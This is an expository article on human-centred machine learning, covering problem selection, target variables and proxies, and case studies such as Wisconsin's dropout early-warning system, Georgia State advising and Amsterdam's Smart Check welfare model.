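# Human-Centred Machine Learning: Problem Choice, Goals, Trust and Social Context

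## What human-centred machine learning is and what it claims

Human-centred machine learning (HCML) is a set of practices that give human and social concerns the same weight as technical ones when building, evaluating, deploying and criticising machine-learning systems. It developed between the computer science fields of machine learning, where researchers mostly compare algorithms on standard datasets, and human-computer interaction (HCI), where they mostly study people as they use computers. Its central claim is that the problem developers choose, the goal they set, how far people rely on the output and the setting in which they use it all matter as much to a system's success or failure as the quality of the model.

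### From a problem to an outcome

*The Machine Learning Algorithm as Creative Musical Tool* (Fiebrink and Caramiaux, 2016) describes machine learning as a computer system's ability to find structure in a dataset and use it to make predictions about new data. *Human-Centered Machine Learning* (Gillies, Fiebrink and colleagues, 2016) uses face recognition as an example. A programmer could try to work out what makes something a face and write that reasoning as code, but it is much easier to collect a large set of face images and let an algorithm find the regularities.

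*Training* adjusts a mathematical rule until it fits the examples, and the *model* is the resulting rule. A *prediction* is the model's output for a new input, which may be a guess about the present (this photograph shows a face) or the future (this borrower will default). *Deployment* begins when an organisation uses the model on real cases.

Telling a decision-maker that a risk is 80 per cent can improve an outcome only through what the decision-maker then does. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and sets out the steps between a patient's record and the patient's outcome. For sepsis, a life-threatening condition that hospitals try to catch early, the model takes what the hospital knows, X, and returns a risk score, R(X) = E[Y | X], the expected value of the outcome Y given that information. If Y is 1 for patients who develop sepsis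 and 0 for everyone else, the score is a probability. The hospital picks a threshold t, labels every patient whose score exceeds it as high-risk, and pages a nurse for each one. Someone then makes a decision, D, such as starting treatment, which can change the patient's prospects.

The same steps recur in very different places. Raji and colleagues give four:

| Setting | What the model receives | What people decide | Outcome |
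|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Credit history | Whether to lend, and at what rate | Default within two years |
| Hospital care | Patient history and electronic records | Who gets a bed or early attention | Sepsis |
| Education | Grades | Advising hours, attendance monitoring | Dropout within two years |
| Bail | Background and criminal record | Detention or supportive services | Failure to appear for trial |

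Before any of this, people decide whether to tackle sepsis or dropout with machine learning at all, which is *problem selection*. They also choose the *target variable*, the measurable quantity that developers train the model to predict or maximise. In the full sequence, people choose a problem and set a target, a model predicts, a person decides, and an outcome follows. Developers usually test a model's accuracy on data they held back from training, which measures only how well its predictions match recorded outcomes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is true whatever technique produces the prediction, from a simple regression to a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text that answers in ordinary language.

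### Where the idea comes from

The worry is older than modern machine learning. *Towards Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning* (Chancellor, 2022) traces it to engineers of the 1970s who called their work "human-oriented design" to distinguish it from purely technical work. Chancellor's source is a paper by Hedberg and Mumford from an April 1974 conference in Vienna. Mumford and Sackman (1975) collected the conference proceedings in *Human choice and computers*. This early research focused on work, and *Computer Systems and Work Design* (Mumford, 1974) reported on a group of researchers from seven European countries who thought that computers could bring gains or losses depending on how people decided to use them. They wanted designers to identify alternative uses and choose among them based on human psychological needs.

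Gasson (2003), in *Human-Centered Vs. User-Centered Approaches to Information System Design*, supplied the wording that Chancellor quotes, which says designers should ask together what can be produced (technical feasibility) and what should be produced (social desirability). This is the fourth of six tenets Gasson lists, and Gasson credits it to earlier writers. Gasson's own argument was that even design methods called "user-centred" started from a technical problem that somebody had already defined, and worked towards solving it. In one of Gasson's examples, a factory study from 1983, a company wanted a production system that its shop-floor workers could control, but found none on the market. The designers of such systems had assumed that managers would want to stop workers from "tampering" with the settings, and better screens and buttons would not have solved that problem.

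The organisers of a workshop at CHI 2016, a major HCI conference, proposed "human-centered machine learning" as a title for a shared set of values and approaches. They objected that people talk about machine learning as if algorithms worked alone on data that collected itself. This hides the labour of tuning algorithms and gathering data, as well as the decision about what to model. Several of the organisers worked on music and gesture, and their examples reflect this. A user who builds a gesture controller supplies a few movements, tries the result, changes the examples and may well change the list of gestures too. Gillies and colleagues observed that users doing this kind of work often start without a fixed concept for a model to match, so a standard accuracy score can miss what they care about.

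A journal special issue followed in 2018. In *Introduction to the Special Issue on Human-Centered Machine Learning*, Fiebrink and Gillies presented nine papers and widened the scope to include people affected by a system as well as those who build or use one. One of the nine papers shows how a goal can change the technical work. Kim and Pardo wanted to help people mark more quickly where a given sound occurs in long recordings, so their system presented the clips most likely to contain the sound. People finished about twice as fast as they did by hand. If the goal had been a fully automatic annotator, a conventional design would have asked the person about the clips that the algorithm found most ambiguous or informative.

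### Chancellor's definition and five practices

When Chancellor wrote, some people defined HCML by values such as fairness, others by methods such as interviews, and others by fields of application such as health. Chancellor found all three definitions too narrow and instead defined HCML as a set of five practices for work that "balances technical innovation with an equivalent focus on human and social concerns".

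The first is to make sure that machine learning is the right approach. Chancellor's team had considered a system to keep graphic posts about mental health away from content moderators. The plan was based on the assumptions that moderators should not see such posts and that a filter would substantially reduce how many they see. It also would not change their pay, their working conditions or the rest of the psychological strain. Chancellor would start by asking the people concerned what they need, and accepts that the right answer may be to build nothing.

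A team that has decided to use machine learning should recognise that it takes a position when it defines the problem. Chancellor admits to sometimes framing mental illness as a yes-or-no state because this made the problem easier to solve, although it left out relapse and recovery. Predicting criminality from police photographs is a much worse framing, because arrest and conviction depend on law and policing, which differ from country to country. In a summary for GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota, Chancellor makes the point more bluntly, calling decisions in machine learning "political".

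Another practice is to look beyond the user. Face recognition at an airport has two obvious users, the passenger and the customs agent, but it also affects people caught in the background, people whose photographs were used as training data, and travellers who refuse the scan and may face a longer wait or closer scrutiny. Chancellor also wants computer scientists to treat contributions from sociology, gender and race studies or organisational studies as part of the field, and to recognise them with publications and academic posts. The last practice is to expect sociotechnical failures, which error rates do not reveal, and to study who is affected and how they cope. For example, a language system that handles African-American Vernacular English badly has a technical fault, but that fault stems from someone's decision about which speakers to prioritise.

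Microsoft and other companies issue design guidelines for how a finished product should behave, whereas Chancellor's practices begin before anyone has agreed to build one. Chancellor argues for the practices from the history of the idea and from a decade of research on mental health and social media, but does not compare projects that followed them with projects that did not.

### Neighbouring approaches

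HCML is most closely related to user-centred design, and the boundary between them is unclear. *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), uses "human-centred" instead of "user-centred" to cover effects on stakeholders other than users, though it notes that people often treat the two terms as synonyms in practice. ISO's definition of "user" is already fairly broad and includes people who operate a system, use its output or maintain it. But it doesn't include a defendant whose risk score a judge reads. User-centred design in the narrow sense could give the judge an excellent screen without considering the defendant, whereas HCML has to consider both.

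Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues began to develop in the 1990s, considers both. It applies to any technology and starts from values such as privacy or autonomy. It then identifies the people whom a technology affects, directly or indirectly, and carries their values into the design. Chancellor, who declined to define HCML by a list of values, treats value-sensitive algorithm design as one tool that a team might use after analysing its project's stakeholders and their needs.

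Human-centred AI is the broader and now more common label. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, gave it a precise meaning. An influential scale from 1978 ranked systems on ten levels from full human control to full computer autonomy, so more automation always meant less human control. Shneiderman treated automation and human control as two separate axes. A digital camera can automate a great deal and leave the photographer in charge, an airbag has to act without human input, and a piano is for people who want to play it themselves. For complex and poorly understood tasks, the aim is both high automation and high human control. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, the opening chapter of a handbook, describes the field as making systems that augment people rather than replace them, and *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025)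 lists human-centred machine learning as one area within it.

That classification is fair by subject matter, but the two approaches start from different questions. Shneiderman is mainly concerned with who controls a system and how well it performs when they use it. A judge who may freely overrule a bail score keeps a good deal of control, but the score could still predict the wrong thing, or address a problem that a text-message reminder of the court date would have solved.

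In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2025) objects to the adjective "human-centred". Guest defines AI as any relationship in which a machine appears to take over some human cognitive labour, however small. On that definition all AI already involves people, as users, as hidden workers or as the thing imitated, so the adjective doesn't distinguish one kind of AI from another. The effect on people does vary. A child who has not yet learned to add and always uses a calculator misses the chance to learn, while an adult who can already add saves time and loses no skill. The objection applies more to the label than to the substance of HCML, because the calculator is equally accurate in both cases and the result depends on who uses it and for what.

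### The thesis, and three ways to read it

An "equivalent focus" is a rule about attention, and one could defend it on moral grounds alone, since people whom a system may harm have a claim to be considered whether or not considering them improves the results. But Chancellor goes further. The journal version of the article, *Toward Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning*, has among its key insights that social values "are as key to ML's success as its technical innovations". That is a claim about causes, and it needs evidence. Laid out as an argument, it has four premises:

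1. Problem: a model helps only where a prediction can lead someone to act differently and to better effect, and some problems are not like that.
2. Goal: the target variable is often a *proxy*, a measurable quantity in place of the thing people care about, and a model can do well on the proxy while the thing itself gets no better.
3. Trust: a prediction works through *reliance*, which is what people do with the output (follow it, change it or ignore it), so the benefit depends on whether their trust rises and falls with how far the system deserves it.
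4. Social context: staffing, money, rules and competing interests settle which decisions are open to people and what comes of them.

Each premise is a claim that something matters, with no indication of how much. The conclusion that these things matter *as much as the model* could mean at least three different things.

It could mean that each is necessary, so that getting any one of them badly wrong removes the benefit, however good the model. Evidence for this would be a deployment that failed on one of them while everything else was in order, and Liu and colleagues describe a trial that comes close. Researchers randomised which caseworkers had access to a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so its suggestions could do little good, whatever their quality. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely deployed commercial tool, is less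 clear evidence. It had a reported AUC above 0.80, meaning that it would rank a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it at least four times in five. Outside evaluators found that it missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18 per cent of all hospital patients. Staff may well tire of so many alerts, but the model itself also performed poorly in its new surroundings, which is a reason to care about models too. Necessity is a modest claim, since electricity is also necessary, and a single system that did good despite a badly chosen goal would refute the claim in its strict form.

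On a stronger reading, each factor explains as much of the *variation* in outcomes as model quality does. To show this, researchers would need many deployments with comparable measures of the model, the other four factors and the result, or experiments that vary several of them at once. Mixed results alone are not enough. Liu and colleagues compare two studies, for example. In a six-year randomised trial, data-driven advising raised graduation at Georgia State University by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout suggested weak or no effects. The two differ in the model, the age of the students, the help on offer and the study design, so researchers cannot tell from this comparison which difference explains the results.

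The remaining interpretation is that an extra hour or dollar spent on the problem, the goal, trust or the setting returns as much as one spent on the model. A manager with a budget wants to know whether this is true, and answering that requires data on costs as well as effects.

A toy calculation shows how the readings differ. Suppose a hospital's model flags a share c of sepsis cases, staff act in time on a share a of those flags, and earlier treatment saves a share b of the patients they reach. The share of all cases saved is c × a × b. With c = 0.8, a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, that is 24 lives per thousand cases. All three factors are necessary, because no lives are saved if any of them is zero. Raising detection by ten percentage points brings the total to 27, while raising staff response by ten points brings it to 32. But if better detection takes only a cheap software update and better response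 requires a second night shift, the update may still be the better buy. How much of the variation in lives saved a factor "explains" depends on which hospitals are in the sample. If their models detect equally well, the differences all come from a and b, and if their staff and treatment are identical, the differences all come from c. In real cases, the factors also affect one another. Raji and colleagues note that a visibly inaccurate model can lower trust until people dismiss its output, so a low c can also reduce a.

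Some evidence suggests that the returns are not equal. Raji and colleagues cite recent work in which expanding access to a service improved welfare more than selecting recipients more accurately did. Liu and colleagues say organisations should weigh the total cost of owning a system, including upkeep, against whatever else the money could have bought. They also cite a counterargument by Ludwig and colleagues that public money spent on algorithms can have an infinite marginal value, which in the usual accounting means that the spending pays for itself, partly because one agency's tool can serve many others. Both positions can be right because returns depend on where an organisation starts. An agency with a crude model and caseworkers to spare should probably improve the model, while one with a good model and a two-year waiting list should probably hire more caseworkers.

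## Choosing a problem that prediction can help solve

A prediction helps only if someone can act on it, the action works, and the organisation needs better targeting. Suppose a college can forecast which students will drop out. The forecast won't help if the college has no advisers to call those students, or if the calls do no good. If the advisers already know who is struggling but there are too few of them, a more accurate forecast only changes the order in which students get help.

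Some problems are well suited to prediction. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2024) gives the example of Israeli health officials who predicted who was most likely to fall seriously ill with COVID-19 and offered those people vaccines first. The vaccine worked, doses were scarce at first, and the risk varied enormously from person to person, so the order of vaccination mattered a great deal.

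Developers get little help in identifying problems that prediction can help solve. *From Business Problems to AI Solutions* (Trabelsi, Benzarti et al., 2026) reviews 18 published methods for turning a business problem, such as losing too many customers, into a machine-learning task. Four give partial guidance on how to derive the task, and none gives systematic guidance. CRISP-DM, the most widely adopted, has a phase called "business understanding" but offers very little on how to carry it out. The review covers the methods as written, so experienced teams may do better in practice. Most of the methods also assume that a suitable machine-learning task exists, but one set of proposals in the review adds go/no-go gates, where a team can decide to stop.

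### Knowing what will happen and knowing what to do

Even a perfect forecast can leave people unsure how to act. Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, show why with a small mathematical model. A student may be at risk of leaving college because they work too many paid hours, which money would help with, or because they have gaps in school mathematics, which tutoring would help with. Midterm grades reflect both problems, so they predict dropout well but don't show which kind of help the student needs.

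For example, a college might have 16 students, of whom a quarter lack the time to study and a quarter, independently, lack the mathematics. Nine students have neither problem and stay. Three lack only the time, three lack only the mathematics, and one lacks both. The college can fix one problem per student, at a cost of 0.4 times the value of keeping a student.

With a perfect forecast of dropout, the college knows which seven students will leave, but not why. If it tutors all seven, it pays 2.8 and keeps the three who lacked only mathematics, for a net gain of 0.2. If it instead gives a mathematics test and tutors the four who fail, it pays 1.6 and keeps the same three students, for a net gain of 1.4. The net gain is seven times as large with the test, even though the test predicts dropout less well because it misses the three students who lack only time.

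Liu, Barocas and colleagues prove that, in their model, a forecast of the outcome is the best thing to measure only when a single action is decisive, as with the vaccine. This holds even when the planner can combine the forecast with other measurements. However, the model limits the number of measurements and ignores differences in what they cost. A forecast from records that a college already holds may cost almost nothing per student, while finding out why each student is struggling takes an interview. It can still make sense to use the forecast to decide whom to interview, as long as the interviews take place.

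### The prediction-access ratio

Even where one action clearly works, the organisation may gain more from offering it to more people than from choosing recipients better. Perdomo's paper gives a way to compare the two. Let w be the amount by which a person's welfare would improve with a place on the programme, for example the extra years of life from a hip replacement. The planner has places for a share α (alpha) of the population and knows some facts x about each person. A rule π(x) equals 1 for people who get a place and 0 for everyone else. The planner's problem is to

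maximise E[w · π(x)] subject to E[π(x)] ≤ α,

that is, to make the average improvement across the population as large as possible without running out of places. The best rule is to predict each person's improvement and give the places to those with the highest predictions.

The quality of the model is measured by γ² (gamma squared), the share of the variance in w that the model explains. It is 0 if the model does no better than a lottery and 1 if it predicts perfectly. Here w is how much a person would *benefit*, which is different from how badly off they are. A model could predict dropout very well but be little help in identifying which students would gain from tutoring.

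The *prediction-access ratio* is the extra welfare from slightly more places divided by the extra welfare from a slightly better model. Perdomo first works it out for a linear model in which benefits follow a bell curve, and the short form of the result is

ratio ≈ γ / α.

If a model explains 25 per cent of the variance (γ = 0.5) and a programme has places for 2 per cent of students (α = 0.02), the ratio is 0.5 / 0.02 = 25. Adding places therefore appears to be worth 25 times as much as improving prediction.

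The exact theorem gives only a lower and an upper bound, with the lower a quarter of the upper. It applies when places, including any the planner adds, cover less than 5 per cent of the population. If the average benefit is tiny compared with how much benefits differ between people, the bounds here are 6.25 and 25, so the headline figure is the top of the range. A larger average benefit raises both bounds, because even places assigned at random then do some good.

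The ratio also follows directly from the linear model, in which total welfare is αμ + γσφ(z). Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the benefit, z is the cut-off that leaves a share α of a standard bell curve above it, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z. With μ close to zero, increasing places from 2 to 3 per cent of students raises total welfare by about 40 per cent. Raising γ from 0.50 to 0.51, which takes the variance explained from 25 to 26 per cent, raises total welfare by 2 per cent. The ratio for steps of this size is about 20.

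But these steps are very different in size, since one adds 50 per cent more places and the other improves a model only marginally. If the existing places cost $1 million a year, the extra ones cost about $500,000, and the planner should prefer the better model if it costs less than about $25,000. The gap nearly disappears when the changes are compared in proportional terms. By the same formula, 1 per cent more places adds about 0.85 per cent to total welfare, and a 1 per cent increase in γ adds 1 per cent. The ratio is therefore an exchange rate that a planner has to combine with prices, and a value of 25 doesn't by itself mean that access is more important than prediction.

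Perdomo's second result covers all-or-nothing benefits, such as graduating, and uses a *probit* model, in which a person benefits if a hidden score that follows a bell curve exceeds a threshold. Here γ² is the share of variance in the hidden score that the model explains. The short formula, √(1 − γ²) / α^(1/(1 − γ²)), gives about 160 for the same programme, but calculating the ratio directly from the paper's welfare formula gives about 14 if 5 per cent of students would benefit and about 18 if 10 per cent would. The short formula omits a term in the full theorem that depends on b, the share of people who would benefit at all, and the theorem holds only when α is below some unspecified value.

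| Version of the calculation (γ² = 0.25, α = 0.02) | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Linear model, short formula | 25 |
| Linear model, bounds in the full theorem, negligible average benefit | 6.25 to 25 |
| Linear model, direct calculation for very small changes | about 21 |
| Probit model, short formula | about 160 |
| Probit model, direct calculation, 5 per cent would benefit | about 14 |
| Probit model, direct calculation, 10 per cent would benefit | about 18 |

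Perdomo concludes that the ratio is almost always larger for all-or-nothing benefits. That may be right when places are extremely scarce, but at 2 per cent the ratio is smaller for them. Access still comes out ahead by a factor of more than ten, before costs, in every direct calculation in the table.

Perdomo sets three limits on the results. First, they apply to goods, such as vaccines or tutoring, that would help many more people than there are places for. They don't apply to interventions such as invasive medical tests, where a good prediction is also valuable because it spares people harm. Second, the planner must know how much it would cost to add places and improve predictions, and how much privacy people would lose through better prediction. Third, the planner must be able to estimate correctly how much each person would benefit. This is hard to do in practice, so a real model could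 well be worth less than the theory suggests.

### What happens with real populations

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, moved from theory to the records of 274,515 German jobseekers. They also changed the goal from total benefit to the share of the people most in need that an employment office would find. They defined this group as those who would stay unemployed for over a year, about 15 per cent of cases. Their model explained 15 per cent of the variance in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical for predictions of this kind.

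Screening the riskiest 10 per cent of jobseekers found 28 per cent of the long-term unemployed, and screening 25 per cent found 56 per cent. To find three-quarters of them, the office would have to screen about 40 per cent of all jobseekers. At this level of accuracy, screening another 10 per cent of jobseekers usually found more of the people in need than improving the model to explain another 10 per cent of the variance would have. The paper calls prediction a "first and last-mile effort" because small improvements to the model matter most when it explains almost nothing or almost everything.

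They then replaced their model with a decision tree of only four levels, which fits on one sheet of paper. The tree found between 1 and 8 per cent fewer of the people in need, depending on how many people the office could screen. A caseworker can read the tree and explain it to a jobseeker. An office might reasonably accept the loss and spend the savings on more screening.

A later paper, *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026), gives reasons not to turn this into a rule. It simulates a cash-transfer programme using survey data on 4,694 Ethiopian households. The planner can spend $13 to survey a household and estimate how poor it is, or $100 to give one more household a transfer. The programme initially surveys 20 per cent of households and gives transfers to 5 per cent.

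If success is measured by the number of poor households that receive money, one more point of transfers raised that number far more than one more point of surveys. But it also cost about eight times as much, and the two effects cancelled out, so the programme already had the right balance. A standard formula from development economics instead counts the same $100 for more the poorer the household is. By that measure, the planner would do better to spend less on transfers and more on surveys, because it matters more to tell the very poor from the merely poor. The households and the model were the same in both cases, so whether prediction was worth paying for depended on a value judgement about whom the money was for.

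Studies disagree in a similar way about whether to target individuals or whole areas. In a theoretical model by Shirali and colleagues, which *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) extends, targeting individuals beats targeting groups such as neighbourhoods only when inequality between the groups is low and the budget is high. But Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of eviction prevention in which outreach to individuals worked substantially better than outreach by neighbourhood. People at risk of eviction may be more scattered than people at risk of other things, in which case knowing where someone lives would be a poor substitute for predicting their individual risk.

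### Wisconsin: accurate scores, uncertain benefit

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. It uses more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 5 to 8 to estimate the chance of graduating from high school on time, and labels the pupil low, moderate or high risk. The state recommends that schools look at the high-risk group first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined nearly a decade of the system's data.

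The scores rank pupils well, so the outcome was predictable, whatever else went wrong. About 97 per cent of the low-risk group graduated on time, against 83 per cent of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70 per cent of the high-risk group. The AUC was 0.80.

The study used a *regression discontinuity design* to find out whether the labels helped. The system labels every pupil whose adjusted score falls below 0.785 as high-risk. Pupils just below and just above that line are almost alike except for the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the line is an estimate of the label's effect. If schools respond to the label with effective help, pupils just below the line should graduate more often than those just above it.

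They did, by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but only 1,888 pupils were close enough to the line to be compared, so the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6. For the step from low to moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. The question remains largely open, because both intervals include an increase of 5 points, which would be as large as the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. Even so, people often cite this as a null result. The design also measures only the effect of one label rather than another for pupils near the line, so it can't show what would have happened if Wisconsin had had no system.

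Two earlier randomised trials of early-warning systems give some support to the pessimistic reading. In a trial of 73 schools and about 38,000 students, schools that adopted a system had slightly less chronic absence after a year, but no fewer suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Schools in the larger trial had serious trouble putting the system into practice, and Perdomo, Britton and colleagues suspect that Wisconsin's schools also lacked the guidance and resources to help students labelled high-risk.

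Their more original argument is that Wisconsin didn't need individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10 per cent of the state's dropouts. Once a prediction took account of a pupil's school and district, adding test scores, absences and other individual data improved it only slightly. A school counsellor still has to choose which pupils to see, but the available data were little help in predicting who within a single school would graduate. Sending help to the schools with the worst records would therefore have done as much for the state's graduation rate, at less cost and without scoring each child.

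This argument assumes that the help works equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. If tutoring does a lot for some of them and nothing for others, information about individuals could be worth having, but it would have to show who benefits from tutoring. The paper also warns against applying the result to places that are less segregated or differently organised, such as New York City.

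### Georgia State: a benefit, but from what?

The 7-point rise in graduation at Georgia State University is the best-known success in this field, but Georgia State was only one of 11 universities in the trial. Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment* covers all 10,037 low-income or first-generation students, 964 of them at Georgia State. Across the whole trial, 70 per cent of both the treatment group and the control group had graduated after six years. In a short review, *Long-Term Follow-Up of a Randomized Controlled Trial*, Arnold Ventures, which helped fund the study, judged the trial well conducted and its findings valid.

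At Georgia State, 68 per cent of the treatment group graduated, against 61 per cent of the control group (p = 0.018). Ithaka S+R tested two outcomes at each of 11 universities and counted any p-value below 0.10 as significant. About two of those 22 tests would be expected to be significant even if the programme had no effect anywhere, and two were. One was the Georgia State result. The other was at the University of California, Riverside, where treated students were 5 percentage points less likely to have graduated or still be enrolled.

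Still, there are good reasons to think the Georgia State result was more than luck. The university had developed the programme and was the only one to continue it past the third year. The effect there was also significantly larger than at the other ten universities combined. The pandemic disrupted advising in the later years, and several universities never offered every part of the programme. The results suggest that this kind of advising can work when a committed institution keeps it up, but that three years of it did not work at the other universities.

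It is much less clear that prediction caused the gains. Treated students got a dedicated adviser, who in most cases started with 150 students or fewer, well below the usual load. They also got alerts from an analytics system and regular reviews of their degree plans. Because the control group got ordinary advising, the trial tested only the package as a whole. A version with the same advisers but no risk scores might have done just as well.

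*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) uses logs of 5,269 meetings to study what Georgia State's advisers did. It tests whether the help they chose was related to students' later results in ways that the data available to an algorithm couldn't explain. The paper estimates that advisers plausibly targeted about two in three interventions using knowledge the algorithm lacked, and their notes mention things like money troubles and career plans. The paper stresses that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient to show expertise, so the true share could be lower. Still, the result fits the example of the 16 students, in which the forecast shows who is in trouble and someone has to find out why.

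Together, the Wisconsin and Georgia State results are better evidence for the need to follow a prediction with a good response than for any conclusion about whether prediction itself works. Even the evidence for needing a good response comes largely from one university out of eleven.

### The case for not building

The programmes so far all offer help, so a mistake mostly means that someone misses out. When a high score brings suspicion, a mistake can mean that someone is wrongly suspected. In 2025 Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reported on Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam hoped would pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look for fraud or error. The city had tried to do this responsibly. It tested the model for bias, consulted outside experts and asked a council that represents welfare recipients, which objected to the whole idea.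 An early version wrongly flagged too many people with a migration background, and the developers corrected for this. In a live pilot, the model wrongly flagged too many women and Dutch nationals instead. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city dropped it.

The prediction-access ratio does not apply to Smart Check, because "expanding access" would mean investigating more people. Smart Check also fails the third part of the premise, because the pilot gave no sign that better targeting was possible. Amsterdam learned this before it used the model on everyone, which is an argument for pilots, although the welfare recipients' council had reached the same conclusion without one.

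Chancellor thinks it is sometimes better to build nothing, and Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan go further in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They criticise any system that uses machine learning to predict an individual's future and then makes decisions about that person based on the prediction. They argue that the same faults recur in these systems. For example, the prediction doesn't show which decision would help, the outcome in the data isn't quite the one that matters, and the people in the training data differ from the people the system is later used on. They would therefore require developers to show that a system avoids these faults before anyone treats it as legitimate.

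*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* sums up this criticism as the claim that such systems "often fail on their own terms". This claim is harder to dismiss than an appeal to fairness alone, because a defender can't say that the gain in efficiency justifies the harm if there is no gain. But the argument then depends on how actual systems have performed, and their record is mixed. Wisconsin's scores were accurate, and the eviction study suggests that predictions about individuals are sometimes much better than the simpler alternative.

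The main argument against refusing to build a model is that somebody will still make the decision. An agency with 500 housing vouchers and 5,000 applicants has to turn most applicants away, with or without a model. Liu, Raji and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" from Johnson and Zhang for what an organisation would do without a model, which is usually to apply crude priority categories or rely on staff judgement. Johnson and Zhang found that the categories for housing vouchers mixed ideas about who deserves help with local ties and health needs, and that nobody had worked out how the categories related to any particular housing outcome. People who build a model at least have to write down what they are trying to predict.

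This reply matters most for bail. New Jersey moved away from cash bail in 2017 and towards an algorithmic assessment of risk, and Liu, Raji and colleagues report that pretrial detention has since fallen by 67 per cent. California's voters rejected a similar proposal after advocacy groups warned of inaccuracy and bias. If the algorithm caused New Jersey's fall, rejecting it would have kept many unconvicted people in jail. However, Liu, Raji and colleagues also note that such tools tend to be introduced alongside wider reforms, which makes it hard to say how much the tool contributed. New Jersey might have achieved much of the fall by telling judges to detain fewer people.

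Both sides tend to assume too much about the alternative. Crude rules can be arbitrary, but in Wisconsin a ranking of schools would have done as well as 40 facts about every child, and in Germany a decision tree that fit on a sheet of paper came close to the full model. A simple rule can therefore be an alternative to both unaided discretion and a complex model. The case for refusing to build a model is strongest where its output exposes people to harm, or where there is no help to offer the people it identifies. It is weakest where rationing is unavoidable, people differ greatly in how much they would benefit, and someone has measured the existing method and found it worse.

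### When users bring their own problems

Everything so far assumes that an organisation picks one problem and builds a system for it. But the developer of a general-purpose LLM doesn't know what problem the next user will bring. Liu, Raji and colleagues deal only with institutions, not individual consumers. Consumers choose a problem each time they type a question, usually without thinking of it as a decision.

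This solves one part of the problem. Georgia State's advisers were useful largely because they knew things that weren't in the university's records, and a student who talks to a chatbot knows those things too. The student can mention the night shifts, ask what to do about them, and act on the answer the same day. A conversation can start from the reason a student is at risk, which a risk score doesn't give the college. Places aren't scarce in the same way, since one student's question doesn't push another student out of the queue. But the things the answer depends on are scarce, such as money for the rent or an appointment with a real adviser.

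Other parts get harder. The user has to recognise which problem to ask about, and a student who asks for help with an essay may instead need fewer hours at work. An organisation that builds a dropout model can hold a meeting about whether it should, consult the people concerned and run a pilot, as Amsterdam did. Nobody holds such a meeting when a caseworker pastes an applicant's file into a chatbot and asks whether it looks suspicious. The caseworker is then using the chatbot as a fraud-detection system that nobody has tested for bias or compared with existing practice. The chatbot's developer can block some kinds of request in advance, but it can't judge whether the caseworker's office has any help to offer, or whether a simpler rule would do. The employer has to answer those questions, but it may not know that its staff are using the chatbot.

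## Setting a system's goal and making it visible

After choosing a suitable problem, an organisation still has to decide exactly what the model should predict. A hospital may want to find the patients who need extra care, but no database has a column for need. Developers have to pick something that is in the database, and the model will predict that, even if it is a poor measure of need.

### Purpose, target variable and metric

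People use the word "goal" for at least three things. A system's *purpose* is what people want it to achieve, such as fewer deaths from sepsis. The *target variable* stands in for that purpose, for example whether certain signs of sepsis appear in a patient's record within six hours. The *metric* is the score developers use to judge the model, such as the AUC. Liu and colleagues borrow a diagram from public programme evaluation that separates an organisation's activities, their short-term results and the organisation's ultimate goals. Target variables tend to come from the short-term results, because organisations record those.

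Guo, Gotz and Wang (2025), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, set out the problem formally. The *construct*, Y*, is what people have in mind, such as whether a patient has long COVID, and the data do not record it directly. The data contain observed outcomes, U, such as a diagnosis code or symptoms still reported after four weeks. Developers combine some of these into a proxy, Y = g(U), for instance by counting a patient as having long COVID if either is present. They then train a model, f, to predict Y from other facts about the patient. Chancellor's yes-or-no version of mental illness is a proxy of this kind.

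Developers can test f by comparing each prediction with the recorded Y, but they can't test g this way because Y* is missing from the data. Whether g is a good choice is a matter of *construct validity*, which means whether a measure captures what people intend it to. Social scientists check this indirectly, by asking whether the measure agrees with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity), stays distinct from things it shouldn't measure (discriminant validity), and predicts what the real thing should predict (predictive validity).

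Some simple statistics show why a better model can't make up for a poor proxy. Suppose predictions have a correlation of r with the proxy, and the proxy has a correlation of s with the construct. The correlation between the predictions and the construct must then lie within

rs ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)).

If r is 0.9 and s is 0.6, it could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.89. If the model predicts the proxy perfectly, so that r is 1, the range shrinks to a single value, 0.6, and the model is exactly as good as the proxy. An imperfect model may be better or worse than the proxy, and you can't tell which from its accuracy on the proxy.

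The target also affects what the metric means, so two teams that both predict sepsis can report scores that aren't comparable if they define the task differently. Guo and colleagues describe how Lauritsen and colleagues compared four common ways to define sepsis prediction. Depending on the definition, the data had one positive case for every 15 negative ones, or one for every 750. A model that never raised an alarm would be right 94 per cent of the time at the first ratio and 99.9 per cent at the second. Even on a metric designed for rare events, the models' scores varied greatly with the definition.

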